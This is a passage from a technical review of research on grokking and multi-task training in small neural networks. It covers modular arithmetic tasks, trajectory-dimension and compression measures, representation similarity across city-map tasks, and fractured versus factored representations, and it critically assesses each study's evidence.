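Both and colleagues varied the size of the network to find out when training succeeds. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu instead studied how networks with far more parameters than the tasks need grok two or three operations at once. The tasks were addition, multiplication and x² + y², all modulo 97, and each had its own head on a shared trunk. Xu trained networks of about 300,000 parameters on half of the 9,409 input pairs, using six weight decay settings with three seeds each.

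### Slower grokking, in almost the same order

With any weight decay above zero, every run grokked all its tasks. These are the average numbers of steps before accuracy on held-out pairs first reached 90%:

| Weight decay | Two tasks: addition | Two tasks: multiplication | Three tasks: addition | Three tasks: multiplication | Three tasks: x² + y² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,300 | 13,100 | 21,100 | 15,300 | 18,400 |
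| 0.5 | 16,300 | 16,200 | 26,300 | 25,000 | 25,800 |
| 0.3 | 28,500 | 28,300 | 54,500 | 53,900 | 54,600 |
| 0.2 | 45,200 | 45,100 | 82,200 | 78,500 | 81,800 |
| 0.1 | 98,000 | 98,800 | 179,900 | 177,900 | 181,400 |

Without weight decay, no network generalised within its limit of 50,000 to 250,000 steps. Those limits may have been too short, since even with a decay of 0.1, one three-task run needed more than 225,000 steps.

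Xu describes a fixed order of grokking in the three-task runs: multiplication, then x² + y², then addition. All three seeds follow this order at a weight decay of 1.0, and in one of those runs the tasks grokked at 17,900, 24,800 and 30,500 steps. At lower decay, the three tasks grokked within about 10% of each other. Multiplication was first or tied for first in 14 of the 15 runs, but addition was clearly last in only seven. With two tasks, multiplication led by an average of 200 steps or fewer at every decay except 0.1, where addition led by 866.

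Xu suggests that x² + y² follows multiplication because the two share some structure, and that addition comes last because it is algebraically different. The difficulty of the individual tasks does not explain the order, because networks trained on a single task with a decay of 1.0 grokked x² + y² first, after 2,000 to 2,500 steps, and addition and multiplication after 2,500 to 3,100.

Joint training also delayed generalisation compared with these single-task times. Addition took four to five times as long alongside multiplication as it did alone, and longer still with all three tasks. Adding x² + y² slowed addition and multiplication at every weight decay, in most cases by a factor of 1.6 to 1.9. This is negative transfer in speed, although the networks that grokked finished near 99% accuracy on every task. The exact factors are uncertain because the timing varies a lot. At a weight decay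 of 1.0, addition took 30,500 steps with one seed and 13,900 with another, and rerunning the first seed took 25,600.

Network size also seems to affect how quickly grokking occurs. In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, Xu trained three-task networks of three sizes. At a weight decay of 1.0, the smallest (315,427 parameters) needed about 25,000 steps to grok and the largest (2.2 million) fewer than 6,400. Competition between tasks for capacity could explain part of this, since Wu and colleagues found that gradient conflict weakened as the shared layer grew. But a larger network might also grok a single task faster, which Xu did not test.

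Learning the operations one after the other can work much worse. Castellon and Biswas, in *Biregular Sparse Initialization Shifts the Rate and Shape of Compositional Escape*, trained a two-layer transformer on addition until it generalised and then introduced multiplication. The model's accuracy on held-out examples typically got stuck near 43%.

### Fewer path directions with a third task

Xu's main evidence that an added task compresses the solution is the trajectory dimension k*, the number of principal directions of the training path needed to rebuild a working network. These are the values for each seed:

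| Weight decay | Two tasks | Mean | Three tasks | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7, 6, 6 | 6.3 | 5, 5, 3 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 4, 4, 5 | 4.3 |
| 0.3 | 5, 6, 6 | 5.7 | 7, 5, 7 | 6.3 |
| 0.2 | 6, 10, 7 | 7.7 | 5, 5, 6 | 5.3 |
| 0.1 | 9, 7, 9 | 8.3 | 5, 5, 8 | 6.0 |

The mean is lower with three tasks at four of the five settings. Xu calls this "constraint-induced compression" and explains it with a version of the counting argument, in which each added task leaves the network less freedom, so the solution has to fit into fewer directions.

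The difference is small, about 1.3 directions on average, and Xu reports it inconsistently. According to one caption, k* was lower with three tasks for every seed and every weight decay, but among the 15 matched pairs of runs it was lower in 12, equal in one and higher in two. According to another passage, k* rises from about five to about seven when the third task is added. Xu also gives no comparable k* for a single task, so the result does not show whether joint training compresses the learned solution relative to single-task training.

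By another measure of the same training runs, however, adding tasks makes the path more complicated. In the attention weights, the first principal direction held 70–94% of the path's variance with one task, 55–77% with two and 49–65% with three. Xu computed k* from all the weights, but the choice of weights does not explain the disagreement. For the one seed with detailed figures, the first direction of the full path also held less of the variance with three tasks (about 92%, averaged over the weight decays) than with two (about 95%). The first five directions together never held more with three tasks than with two.

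The same figures suggest why k* can still fall. When the rebuilt two-task networks passed 90% accuracy, the directions left out held 0.2–0.6% of the path's variance, compared with 0.4–1.2% for the three-task networks. In this seed, then, the three-task networks' path was no simpler, but they usually needed fewer directions because they still worked with slightly more of the path missing.

The effect of network size is another problem for Xu's explanation. If tighter constraints lower k*, spare parameters should raise it, but in Xu's comparison of three sizes, the average k* fell as the networks grew. With a threshold of 95% of the original accuracy, the average over the five weight decays was 4.8 for the smallest network, 4.2 for the middle one and 2.8 for the largest. There seems to be only one run for each combination of size and weight decay.

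The way Xu calculates k* also limits what we can conclude from it. The checkpoints that define the directions probably include the final network or ones very close to it. Checkpoints saved after grokking are nearly identical because the weights change little by then, so they pull the leading directions towards the final weights. As a result, k* may depend on how long training continues after grokking.

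Xu suggests that a grokked network could be described compactly by its starting weights, three to five directions and their coefficients. This description does not count the storage needed for the directions, which together take more space than the final weights. In the comparison with other compression methods, Xu rebuilt only the trunk and kept the trained embeddings and heads, so five directions did not have to reproduce the whole network.

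### Compressing the finished weights

Tests on the final weights address description compression more directly, and the jointly trained networks did badly on them. In the first study, Xu kept the largest half of the weight changes made during training and set the rest to zero. The half that was kept accounted for 99.3% of the total squared size of the changes, but accuracy fell to chance. It recovered only partly when Xu kept 80% of the changes.

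The second study cut the weight change in each trunk matrix to rank 64, half the full rank of 128. The table compares this with rebuilding the trunk from five path directions, for the smallest network:

| Weight decay | Accuracy at rank 64 | Accuracy from five path directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% | 97% |
| 0.2 | 61% | 94% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 98% |
| 1.0 | 3.5% | 97% |

The larger networks showed the same decline from weak to strong decay. But the task heads kept more than 99% accuracy at rank 64, so the difficulty is in the trunk.

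The two measures of compressibility give opposite results for weight decay. As decay rose from 0.1 to 1.0, k* fell in both the two-task and the three-task runs, which Xu takes as a sign that decay acts as compression pressure. But accuracy at rank 64 fell sharply over the same range, so measured by tolerance for truncation, the networks with the strongest decay were the least compressible.

The networks fail even when the whole weight change shrinks by only 5%, so failing the truncation and pruning tests does not mean that the learned rule is complicated. Xu did not run these tests on single-task networks, so it is unclear whether joint training made the weights harder to compress.

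A further experiment tried to measure how much slack a network has during training. At every step, Xu removed a fraction of the gradient component outside the main directions of the path. In the two-task network, removing 1% delayed grokking by 29%, and removing 7% tripled the time it took. With 10–25% removed, the network did not grok within 50,000 steps, but with 50% removed it grokked after about 36,900. The three-task network failed to grok with 10% or more removed. Xu concludes that the two-task network has alternative routes to a solution and the three-task network does not.

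However, the three-task results stop at 25%, where the two-task network failed too. The sharp cut-off at 10% may also be partly due to the limits on training steps. With 7% removed, the two-task network already used 42,600 of its 50,000 steps, and addition in the three-task network took 56,000 of 60,000. The experiment used one seed and one weight decay.

### The same algorithm on differently ordered numbers

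A network that performs several operations could use one mechanism for all of them or separate mechanisms. Researchers understand the algorithms that networks learn for modular arithmetic well enough to look for either.

Transformers that grok modular addition typically place the numbers around circles. For a frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/97, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine. The identity

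cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the matching one for sines let the network combine the angles of a and b into the angle of their sum. It then scores each possible answer c by the cosine of the angle for a + b − c, which is largest when c is right. Several frequencies together separate the right answer from its neighbours.

Multiplication first looked very different from addition, because Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* that its embeddings used all frequencies about equally. Nguyen (2026) showed in *The Discrete-Log Clock* that this result came from analysing the numbers in their usual order. When Nguyen reordered them as the powers of one fixed number, only four frequencies mattered in a network trained on multiplication modulo 113, and 96.9% of the units in its feed-forward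 layer each responded to a single frequency. The network was therefore multiplying by adding exponents, with the same algorithm as for addition.

A jointly trained network could use this by sharing its inner layers and keeping two arrangements of the numbers in its embeddings. Both would easily fit, since four frequencies take up at most eight directions per operation and the embeddings have 128.

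Furuta and colleagues tested which parts of a trained network can be reused for another operation. They trained a one-layer transformer on one operation until it grokked, froze either its embeddings or its inner layers, and put the frozen part into a new network trained on a different operation. Embeddings from addition sped up subtraction and vice versa, but embeddings from addition hindered multiplication and vice versa, even when the new network trained on 90% of the table. Inner layers from addition helped with multiplication and vice versa, as would be expected if the two operations share an algorithm but arrange the numbers differently. However, inner layers from subtraction did not help a new network learn even subtraction, so a failed transfer does not show that two operations need different algorithms.

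Jointly trained networks show a similar division. Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani report in *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models* that networks trained on addition and subtraction use the same frequencies for both, while networks trained on addition and multiplication use different frequencies that overlap in the same embedding dimensions. Furuta and colleagues also found that addition and subtraction produced the same pattern of output scores in a jointly trained network, though networks trained on each separately looked quite different. Joint training seems to have led to a more shared solution for addition and subtraction, but the evidence for addition and multiplication suggests two separate solutions stored in the same embedding dimensions.

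### Four tasks in one network

Yudin (2026), in *Four algorithms in one tiny brain*, trained a much larger transformer, with 4.8 million parameters, on division, addition, the maximum of two numbers, and parity (whether a + b is odd or even), all modulo 149. The four tasks shared an output layer. With each of five seeds, the network reached at least 98% on every task. It grokked the maximum after about 250 steps, parity after 2,800, division after 4,200 and addition after 5,300.

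Yudin found that the final representation arranged each task's answers differently. The answers to addition formed a ring in their usual order, while those to division formed a ring only when ordered by powers. The answers to the maximum lay along a curve from small to large, and those to parity lay at two points on a single axis. To check that the network used these shapes, Yudin moved the representation from one point on a task's shape to another, and the network gave the corresponding new answer in 97–100% of cases.

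Addition and parity overlapped in one direction, which corresponds to the frequency that almost flips sign from each number to the next. Yudin proposes that addition groks last because the network cannot use this direction for addition until it has learned parity. As evidence, Yudin notes that the two tasks' grokking times moved together in every seed, though they were 2,500 steps apart on average. Training the same network without parity would test the explanation. If the explanation is right, addition would grok earlier, which would mean that sharing a feature had delayed it.

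Yudin also reports that addition's ring is already visible in the embeddings, while division's appears only after the first attention step. Attention may not create division's ring, however. It copies information between tokens through linear maps, so the order of powers was probably already in the embeddings, in directions with less variance than addition's. Yudin looked only at the two directions with the most variance at each point, which would miss it.

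### How separate are Xu's tasks?

Xu argues that the three operations occupy almost separate parts of the trunk. The main test identifies the directions in weight space to which one task's loss is most sensitive, removes the top ten from the trained weights, and measures how much accuracy each task loses. The selectivity index is

(own loss − others' loss) / (own loss + others' loss),

where the others' loss is the average for the remaining two tasks. It is 1 if only the targeted task suffers and 0 if all suffer equally. It was above 0.96 in every network. Removing addition's directions, for example, cost addition 10 to 35 percentage points and the other tasks less than one.

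This figure probably includes the task heads. Each head serves only one task, so including them would make the figure high regardless of what happened in the trunk. Inside the trunk, the index was between 0.65 and 0.88. At 0.65 the other tasks lose about a fifth as much as the targeted one, and at 0.88 about a sixteenth. The tasks are therefore partly separate in the trunk but clearly overlap.

Xu's other evidence for separation is weaker because chance alone would produce similar numbers. The tasks' sensitive directions in the trunk overlapped by 0.06 to 0.12, and two random sets of ten directions in a 128-dimensional space would overlap by about 0.08 on a common definition. The weights of the three task heads had cosine similarities between −0.01 and 0.008. Two random vectors of the same length (12,416 numbers) would typically have a similarity of about 0.01 in magnitude, so the heads may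 have been unrelated from the start.

Xu's evidence that the tasks share structure has a similar problem. Removing any one of the first three path directions ruined all three tasks, which Xu interprets as a sign of a common backbone. But these directions hold most of the weight change, and much smaller disturbances also make the networks fail.

The most specific evidence for sharing comes from *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, also by Xu. Because x² + y² = (x + y)² − 2xy, a network could build the quadratic task from addition and multiplication. Xu nudged the attention weights along the directions in which training was changing them most and recorded which inputs were most affected. In a network trained only on x² + y², the response had no clear frequency. In the three-task network its strongest frequency was 26, the same as for addition, and that frequency's share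 of the response rose from 0.09 to 0.20. A uniform response would give about 0.02.

This is suggestive, but Xu measured the response in the trunk, which also serves addition, so frequency 26 could appear there even if the x² + y² head did not use it. In the single-task network, addition-type and multiplication-type features together explained only 16% of the response. Xu proposes training x² + y² with only addition or only multiplication to see what each contributes.

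### Penalties that pull tasks apart

The answer depends partly on the training penalty. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (October 2026) describes a feed-forward network with three hidden layers of 300 units that learned five tasks at once, computing a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) from pairs of seven-bit numbers. The researchers switched off each weight in turn to measure its effect on each task. For each task, they then selected the quarter of the weights in each matrix with the largest effect, excluding any with no effect.

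With only the weights selected for one task, the network retained most of its accuracy on that task and did worse on the others. Weights near the input tended to matter for several tasks, and weights in deeper layers for fewer. Twenty-three runs of a small transformer showed the same broad pattern, though accuracy on the other tasks fell by varying amounts.

The separation was strongest when training penalised the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero. The researchers scored how concentrated each weight's effect was on one task. In the deepest layer, the median score was 0.28 without a penalty and 0.88 with a fairly strong one. With a penalty on squared weights, each task had a larger set of weights, the deeper layers were less specialised, and accuracy was lower when the researchers kept only one task's set.

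Weight decay is closer to the squared penalty, which penalises shared units less than separate copies, so it is not surprising that the operations in Xu's networks are hard to separate. It also fits this that addition and multiplication no longer overlapped when Dalal and colleagues added an absolute-size penalty on the frequencies in groups of embedding dimensions. One network can do the same tasks with mixed or separate features, and the penalty affects which it learns.

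The sparsity study also tested whether the parts can be reused. The researchers fed the output of the weights selected for addition into the weights selected for multiplication and obtained a(a + b) without further training. With the stronger penalties, this did at least as well as the full network. However, the researchers chose the order of the steps themselves and converted the intermediate result back into a valid input. The experiment shows that the parts can be combined, but the trained network may compute a(a + b) in another way.

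### Mixtures that help and mixtures that fail

Training on several operations together should help more if they share an arrangement of the numbers. Furuta and colleagues tested this with one-layer transformers, using three seeds per experiment and, in most cases, 30% of each operation's table for training. With this share, addition, subtraction and multiplication each grokked alone, but a mixture of all three did not. With a larger share, the network grokked all three together, which they call "co-grokking". Multiplication improved more slowly than the others, the reverse of the order in Xu's networks. One possible reason is that addition and subtraction favour the same arrangement, while multiplication favours a different one.

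Some mixtures of polynomials did better:

| Hard task | Share of the table needed alone | Trained with | Result with 30% of each table |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab + b | 50% | a + b | Grokked |
| a² + ab + b² | 80% | a² + b² and (a + b)² | Grokked |
| a³ + ab | 90% | (a + b)³ | Improved, then levelled off |

The network trained on the same number of main-task examples in the mixtures as alone, so the auxiliary tasks reduced how much of the main task's table it needed. A simple explanation for the second mixture, which Furuta and colleagues do not mention, is that a² + ab + b² is the average of a² + b² and (a + b)², so a network that can do both of the easier tasks has nearly solved the hard one. The tasks in the third mixture have no such relation. None of these experiments includes auxiliary tasks with shuffled labels as a control.

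A student report from the University of California, San Diego, found large gains in speed. Yue, Li and colleagues, in *Shortening the Loss Plateau*, trained a two-layer transformer on division, addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 97, with the operation named in the input. The four operations shared each batch of 512 examples, so each received only about a quarter of it. The last column of the table adjusts for this:

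| Operation | Steps to 95% alone | Steps in the four-task mixture | Mixture steps divided by four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division | 334,000 | 75,750 | 18,900 |
| Subtraction | 148,000 | 124,650 | 31,200 |
| Multiplication | 62,800 | 68,250 | 17,100 |
| Addition | 56,800 | 104,150 | 26,000 |

Every operation grokked after fewer examples of that operation in the mixture than when trained alone. Measured in training steps, only division and subtraction grokked sooner, and addition took almost twice as long. The most effective mixture was division with multiplication, where the network grokked both after about 5,600 steps. Multiplication adds the numbers' exponents and division subtracts them, so both operations need the numbers in the same order. Division generalised later when trained with only addition or only subtraction than when trained alone.

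These results seem to come from single runs, and the baseline was slow. Yue and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.001, at which a network trained on division alone took 334,000 steps to grok. Xu used weight decay between 0.1 and 1.0, at which single-task networks grokked within a few thousand steps, and found that joint training delayed grokking. An auxiliary task may help most when nothing else pushes the network away from memorising.

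Another of their experiments supports this interpretation. When they trained the network on division alone, with much smaller initial weights, it generalised after about 1,050 steps, sooner than in any of the mixtures.

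## Whether networks trained on different tasks come to represent the world alike

Different orderings of the same numbers suit addition and multiplication, so a network that learns both operations may keep two arrangements. Other tasks have more in common, because all their answers depend on the same facts about the same objects. The Multitask Scaling Hypothesis predicts that networks trained on several such tasks develop similar representations, even if no two networks learn the same tasks. Park tested this prediction on a map of the world.

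### Seven questions about the same cities

Park placed 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants on a flat map and gave each a random number as its name. The training data contained no coordinates, only strings such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", which gives the distance between two cities. The networks learned to continue these strings character by character. The other six tasks are to find the area of a triangle, an angle, the perimeter of a polygon, or the compass direction from one city to another, and to determine whether a city lies inside a polygon or whether two line segments cross. To answer for a new combination of cities, a network has to infer something about their positions from other answers.

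Park trained six-layer transformers of width 128 from scratch, one task per network, with three seeds for each task. The networks for all tasks except crossing reached high accuracy, and a linear probe could recover the coordinates from them almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of the variation that the probe accounts for) close to 1.

However, the networks arranged this information very differently. When Park plotted the directions with the most variance, the cities formed long threads in the distance networks, a curved sheet in the angle networks, separate clusters in the compass networks and a diffuse cloud in the networks trained to classify whether a city lies inside a polygon. These shapes were broadly similar across seeds and appeared in roughly the first 15% of training. They hardly changed after that, although accuracy kept improving for much longer.

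In the fifth layer, the CKA between networks trained on different single tasks was as low as 0.48 and varied a good deal between seeds of the same task. Networks trained on Distance were the least similar to those trained on the other tasks in every layer that Park measured.

The tasks also differ in which maps they allow. The area of every triangle stays the same if the whole map is sheared, and a city inside a polygon stays inside it under any uniform stretching. Distances fix the map up to rotation, reflection and a shift. A second task could therefore rule out some of the maps that the first allows. But this cannot fully explain why the representations differ, because distance leaves the least freedom of the three tasks and still produced the most unusual representation.

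### Most of the alignment comes with the second task

Networks trained on two tasks each were much more alike. In the fifth layer, every pair of these networks had a CKA above 0.84, and those trained on the same two tasks from different seeds had at least 0.89.

To test the hypothesis properly, Park compared networks with no task in common, such as one trained on distance and triangle area and another on perimeter and the inside task. For one seed, Park trained a network on every possible pair and triple of tasks, which gives 105 such comparisons among the pairs and 70 among the triples. From the fourth layer on, the average CKA was about 0.85 for networks trained on either two or three tasks. A third task increased the average further only in the third layer.

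Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that CKA scores can mislead because wider networks score higher by chance, as do deeper ones if researchers search for the best-matching pair of layers. After they corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence among large image and language models disappeared, although the models still agreed on which inputs were close neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) disputes part of this, finding that in one family of language models the trend towards convergence persists at a fixed depth and does not come from width.

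These problems have little effect on Park's result. All the networks in the main comparison have the same size, and Park compared them layer by layer. With 256 numbers per city and about 4,500 cities, unrelated representations would have a CKA of only about 0.05. The networks that failed to learn crossing provide a further check, since their CKA with the others was close to zero.

The number of distinct rows is a more serious confound. Every network trained on 42 million rows in total, but each task had only one million distinct rows. A single-task network therefore trained on the same million rows 42 times, while a three-task network trained on three million rows 14 times each. Park did not train a single-task network on three million distinct rows, so part of the alignment might come from more varied data of any kind.

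The result also depends on which cities are compared. Park left out cities whose numbers begin with zero, which formed separate clusters in the representations. These cities may cluster separately because numerical answers never begin with zero, so a leading zero shows that a number is a name. The networks' representations thus reflect how the data are written as well as the map.

A probe could recover the coordinates from networks trained on any one of the six learnable tasks, so the readable content was almost the same across these tasks. Adding a second task therefore mainly changed how the networks arranged information they already had. In a network trained on all seven tasks, the directions with the most variance showed a recognisable world map without a probe. This suggests that the coordinates took up a larger share of the variance, which would be a form of representation compression,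 but Park does not report how many directions held most of the variance.

### A task that networks learned only in company

A network trained on the crossing task alone never did much better than chance, and a probe could not recover the coordinates from it. But when Park paired crossing with any of the other six tasks, the network learned both. It did so with half as many training rows for crossing, because the total number of rows stayed the same and the two tasks split them equally.

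Park suggests that the other task leads the network to build a map, which it can then use for the crossing task. This would be the same kind of help that Both and colleagues found when PROD gave ADD a useful grouping of the numbers. Whether two segments cross depends on the positions of four cities at once, and getting some of these right may help little until the rest are right too. The network is large enough for the task, since one of the same size can learn all seven tasks. So the added task made a solution easier to find, but the experiment gives no evidence that it made the solution smaller.

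### Adding a hundred invented cities

If a network uses one map for all its tasks, teaching it the position of a new city through one task should let it answer questions about that city in the others. To test this, Park invented 100 cities in the middle of the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and continued training the seven-task network on 100,000 examples of a single task involving these cities. The training data also included 20,000 of the original examples to keep the network from forgetting the other cities. It also had a few hundred examples of each task without Atlantis.

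Park scored each task from 0, for no improvement on questions about Atlantis, to 1, for the same performance as on ordinary cities. For numerical tasks the score is logarithmic, so if the error starts at 1,000 and is 10 for ordinary cities, reducing it to 100 scores 0.5.

The results differed greatly by task. Training on angles improved the network's answers about Atlantis on all the tasks. Training on distances enabled it to answer distance questions about the new cities but did not help on the other tasks. Training on one task also tended to help more on another when the networks trained on each task alone had similar representations. Park calls this puzzling, because those networks were trained separately and the seven-task network was supposed to have one common map.

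Park then trained the network on two tasks at once with Atlantis cities, using all 21 possible pairs and four seeds for each. The simplest expectation is that a pair does as well on each task as the better of its two members does alone. For example, if training on angles alone gives a score of 0.8 on compass questions and training on another task gives 0.1, training on both should give 0.8. Many pairs came close to this, but pairs that included distance fell short, so adding distance data made the network worse at other questions about the new cities. This is negative transfer between tasks that the network already performed well on ordinary cities.

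Park fitted a linear probe on 4,000 ordinary cities, then applied it to Atlantis to find where the network had placed the new cities. The errors were almost ten times larger when the added training had included distance than when it had not. When Atlantis was in the training data from the start, the network placed it as accurately as any other city, so its location did not cause the larger errors.

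A network twice as wide, with about four times as many parameters, had the same difficulty, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to explain it. Park's explanation is that training on distance stores the new cities in directions that the other tasks do not use. All the tasks may normally use the same map, but further training on one of them will not necessarily update it.

Park calls tasks like distance "divergent", meaning that their single-task representations differ from those of other tasks. But distance is the only clear example among the seven, so it's uncertain whether low CKA identifies harmful tasks in general. Perimeter, which is a sum of distances, did not stand out this way. Park describes the link between low CKA and harm as a correlation and does not claim that making the representations more similar would remove the harm.

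### Sixteen tasks on integers or permutations

Meng and colleagues trained networks on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tasks, then fitted linear probes to predict properties that the networks had not been trained to compute. The integer tasks include addition, multiplication, comparison and the greatest common divisor. Each permutation task involves counting some property of a reordered list. For example, [3, 1, 4, 2] has two "descents", places where a number is followed by a smaller one.

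For transformers trained on integer tasks, the average probe R² on held-out properties rose steadily from 0.200 with one task to 0.371 with sixteen. For permutations it was 0.207 with one task, 0.259 with two, 0.272 with four, 0.308 with eight and 0.301 with sixteen. But a transformer with random weights already scored 0.215 on the permutation probes, slightly more than the network trained on one task, so training on eight or sixteen tasks improved on an untrained network by only about 0.09. Meng and colleagues do not report this baseline for integers. They also trained simpler networks without attention on integers, and these did not show the rise.

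These scores also fall far short of the near-perfect map that Park's probes recovered. This is not surprising, because all of Park's tasks depend on the same two coordinates for each city, while the properties of integers or permutations do not all follow from a few common variables.

The network trained on sixteen tasks reached 35% accuracy on addition, compared with 86% for the network trained on eight, even though probes recovered more information from the sixteen-task network's activations. The number of training steps was fixed, so the sixteen-task network was trained on half as many examples of each task.

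To test whether networks can use what they have learned, Meng and colleagues trained them further on twenty examples of a new task, finding the number that comes before a given one:

| Earlier training | Accuracy on the new task |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Four tasks | 0.3% |
| Eight tasks, including "add one" | 72% |
| The same tasks without "add one" | 17% |
| Sixteen tasks, including "add one" | 21% |
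| Sixteen tasks, with twice as many training steps | 36% |

The benefit depended mostly on one closely related task, "add one". Removing it lowered the result from 72% to 17%. A lack of practice on the other seven tasks cannot explain this fall, because each of them then took up a larger share of training. The spread between seeds was large, at 11 percentage points for the first figure and 13 for the second, but much smaller than the 55-point fall.

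The last row of the table separates the effect of the number of tasks from that of the number of examples per task. With twice as many training steps, the sixteen-task network saw as many examples of each task as the eight-task network but reached only half its accuracy. Having fewer examples per task therefore explains part of the drop in accuracy. The rest seems to come from the eight extra tasks, though Meng and colleagues tested this for only one new task.

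The earlier training helped little on other new tasks. After twenty examples, the eight-task network reached 8% on modular addition, although it had already learned ordinary addition, and it failed completely at sorting. On permutations, pretrained networks adapted to new properties better than networks starting from random weights when both used the same learning rate, by 12 points at a low rate but only 3 at a higher one. When the two groups used different learning rates, the pretrained networks did no better, scoring 33.6% against 34.3%.

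### When related tasks make representations similar

Meng and colleagues also measured CKA between permutation networks. For networks trained on one property each, CKA averaged 0.138 when the two properties were mathematically related and 0.090 when they were not. Both are low, since unrelated vectors would score about 0.06 by chance.

A second comparison gave clearer evidence. Two related properties can give the same answer when one is computed on a permutation and the other on a transformed version of it. For example, the number of "recoils" in a permutation is the number of descents in its inverse, the permutation that undoes it. The inverse of [3, 1, 4, 2] is [2, 4, 1, 3], which has one descent, so the original has one recoil. Meng and colleagues found that CKA was higher when one network received a permutation and the other received the appropriate transformed version than when both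 received the same input or the wrong transformation was used. This held for all eight pairs of properties they tested, so the networks' representations reflect how the properties are related.

They then trained networks on four properties each and varied how many of one network's properties were related to a property in the other. The average CKA was 0.294 with no related pairs, 0.275 with one, 0.266 with two and 0.365 with four. Only one of the twelve sets of networks showed a steady rise. If overlap between the tasks determined how similar the representations became, the increase should have been clearer.

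Even so, all four averages, though still far from 0.85, are well above the 0.09 to 0.14 for networks trained on one property. This agrees with Park's finding that training on more tasks makes networks more alike.

### Similar representations need not be compact

These results do not establish compression, although a network with a common map seems to need less room than one with a separate map for each task. Neither Park nor Meng and colleagues measured how many parameters, bits or directions the solutions needed, and both studies compared networks of a fixed size. The higher probe scores that Meng and colleagues found may even be a sign of less representation compression, because reading more properties from a layer can take more directions.

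Alignment between networks also does not show how tasks share representations inside one network. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) studied this more directly by training transformers with eight layers of width 512 on sequences of moves from two games at a time. One pair was ordinary Othello, in which players turn over the opponent's pieces by trapping them between their own, and a variant that removes trapped pieces from the board.

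Linear probes found a direction in the network's activations for the state of each square, such as whether it held an opponent's piece. Adding one of these directions to the activations made the network choose its next moves as if the square had changed. The directions for ordinary Othello worked almost as well in the variant games as the variants' own directions, so one network used largely the same representation of the board for both games. Training on a second game slightly lowered the network's score on ordinary Othello, from 0.995 to about 0.992 on a scale where 1 is the best possible prediction.

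However, when both games had the same rules but the second used scrambled names for the squares, the two games' directions for the same square were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.03. Applying a single rotation to one game's set of directions raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions rotated in the same way. The network had therefore learned the same structure twice in different orientations.

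CKA ignores rotations, so it would probably rate these two representations as nearly identical, even though the network either used separate sets of directions for the two games or assigned the same set differently in each. With separate sets, the representation could take up to twice as many directions as it needs. The representations of two tasks can therefore be almost perfectly aligned even if the network doesn't share what it stores between them. Similarly, Howe and Wingate's language models relearned the same language for each copy of the vocabulary.

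### The case against trusting similar outputs

Kumar and colleagues argue that good performance does not show whether a network has a well-organised representation. Their main example is a network that draws a skull. It takes the position of a point and returns the colour there, so each hidden unit's activations can also be drawn as a picture. Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred this network over many generations by choosing the images they liked. Kumar and colleagues then trained a network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to copy the image by gradient descent.

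The two skulls look the same, but the networks produce them in different ways. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and is used for both sides of the face. Changing a single weight can open the jaw or close an eye. In the trained network, the symmetry appears only at the output, after twelve layers, and changing a weight distorts the image in a disorderly way. Kumar and colleagues call this second kind of representation "fractured", because it encodes one regularity several times, and "entangled", because it mixes features that should be separate.

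They ask whether the fracturing would disappear if a network had to draw two, four or eight skulls. A single symmetry rule might become the best way to fit them all, or the extra skulls might make the network even more fractured. They did not run that experiment, but they worry about learning everything at once, because a network trained on calculus before its arithmetic is reliable may develop a separate, rough kind of arithmetic for calculus. Park mentions fractured representations as one possible reason new cities might fail to fit into the map.

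Kumar and colleagues also distinguish a good representation from a compressed one. The smallest network that draws a skull might have no separate control for the jaw, because the jaw never moves in the training image. So even if joint training produced a smaller solution, that solution would not necessarily be easier to adapt to new tasks. But their evidence comes from only a few images, which people had selected over many generations, so the bred networks are an unusual standard for comparison.

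In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) reply directly that their results give "reason for representational optimism". They trained transformers to predict sequences produced by five hidden processes running in parallel. At each step the models saw only one symbol, which combined the outputs of all five, and nothing in the input showed that there were separate processes.

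Tracking each process takes two dimensions, so five separate records take ten. A network could instead record every combination of states, which would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. Capturing 95% of the variance would take 135 directions for the combined record and ten for the separate records, and it took 11 for the trained network. A network wide enough for the full combined record gave similar results. Shai and colleagues used no weight decay, so the compact solution did not come from a penalty on large weights.

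They also added noise that made the processes impossible to track separately without losing information. Networks still moved to about ten dimensions early in training. With little noise they stayed there, and with more noise they later expanded to make better predictions. This suggests that training itself favours separate, compact representations, at least at first.

The result is strong evidence that the network compresses its representation instead of recording every combination. It does not show that learning the processes together saved anything, because five networks trained on one process each would also need ten dimensions in total, two per network. The processes in the main experiment were independent, so they had nothing to share. Kumar and colleagues' skull illustrates a different problem, since two halves of the image follow the same rule but the network learns that rule more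 than once.

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, revisited the Picbreeder images and found that gradient training sometimes produces better-organised networks. They repeatedly removed hidden units that behaved almost like another unit in the same layer and trained the network further. In one case this reduced 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining units showed clearer symmetry. The method worked best at a particular depth for each image.

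Smaller size alone did not produce this structure. Three other pruning methods left the same number of weights as Do and colleagues' method, but a small change to any of those weights made the image unrecognisable to the model used to evaluate it. With Do and colleagues' method, the image stayed recognisable after at least some of the changes. Two networks with the same capacity compression can therefore have very different representations.

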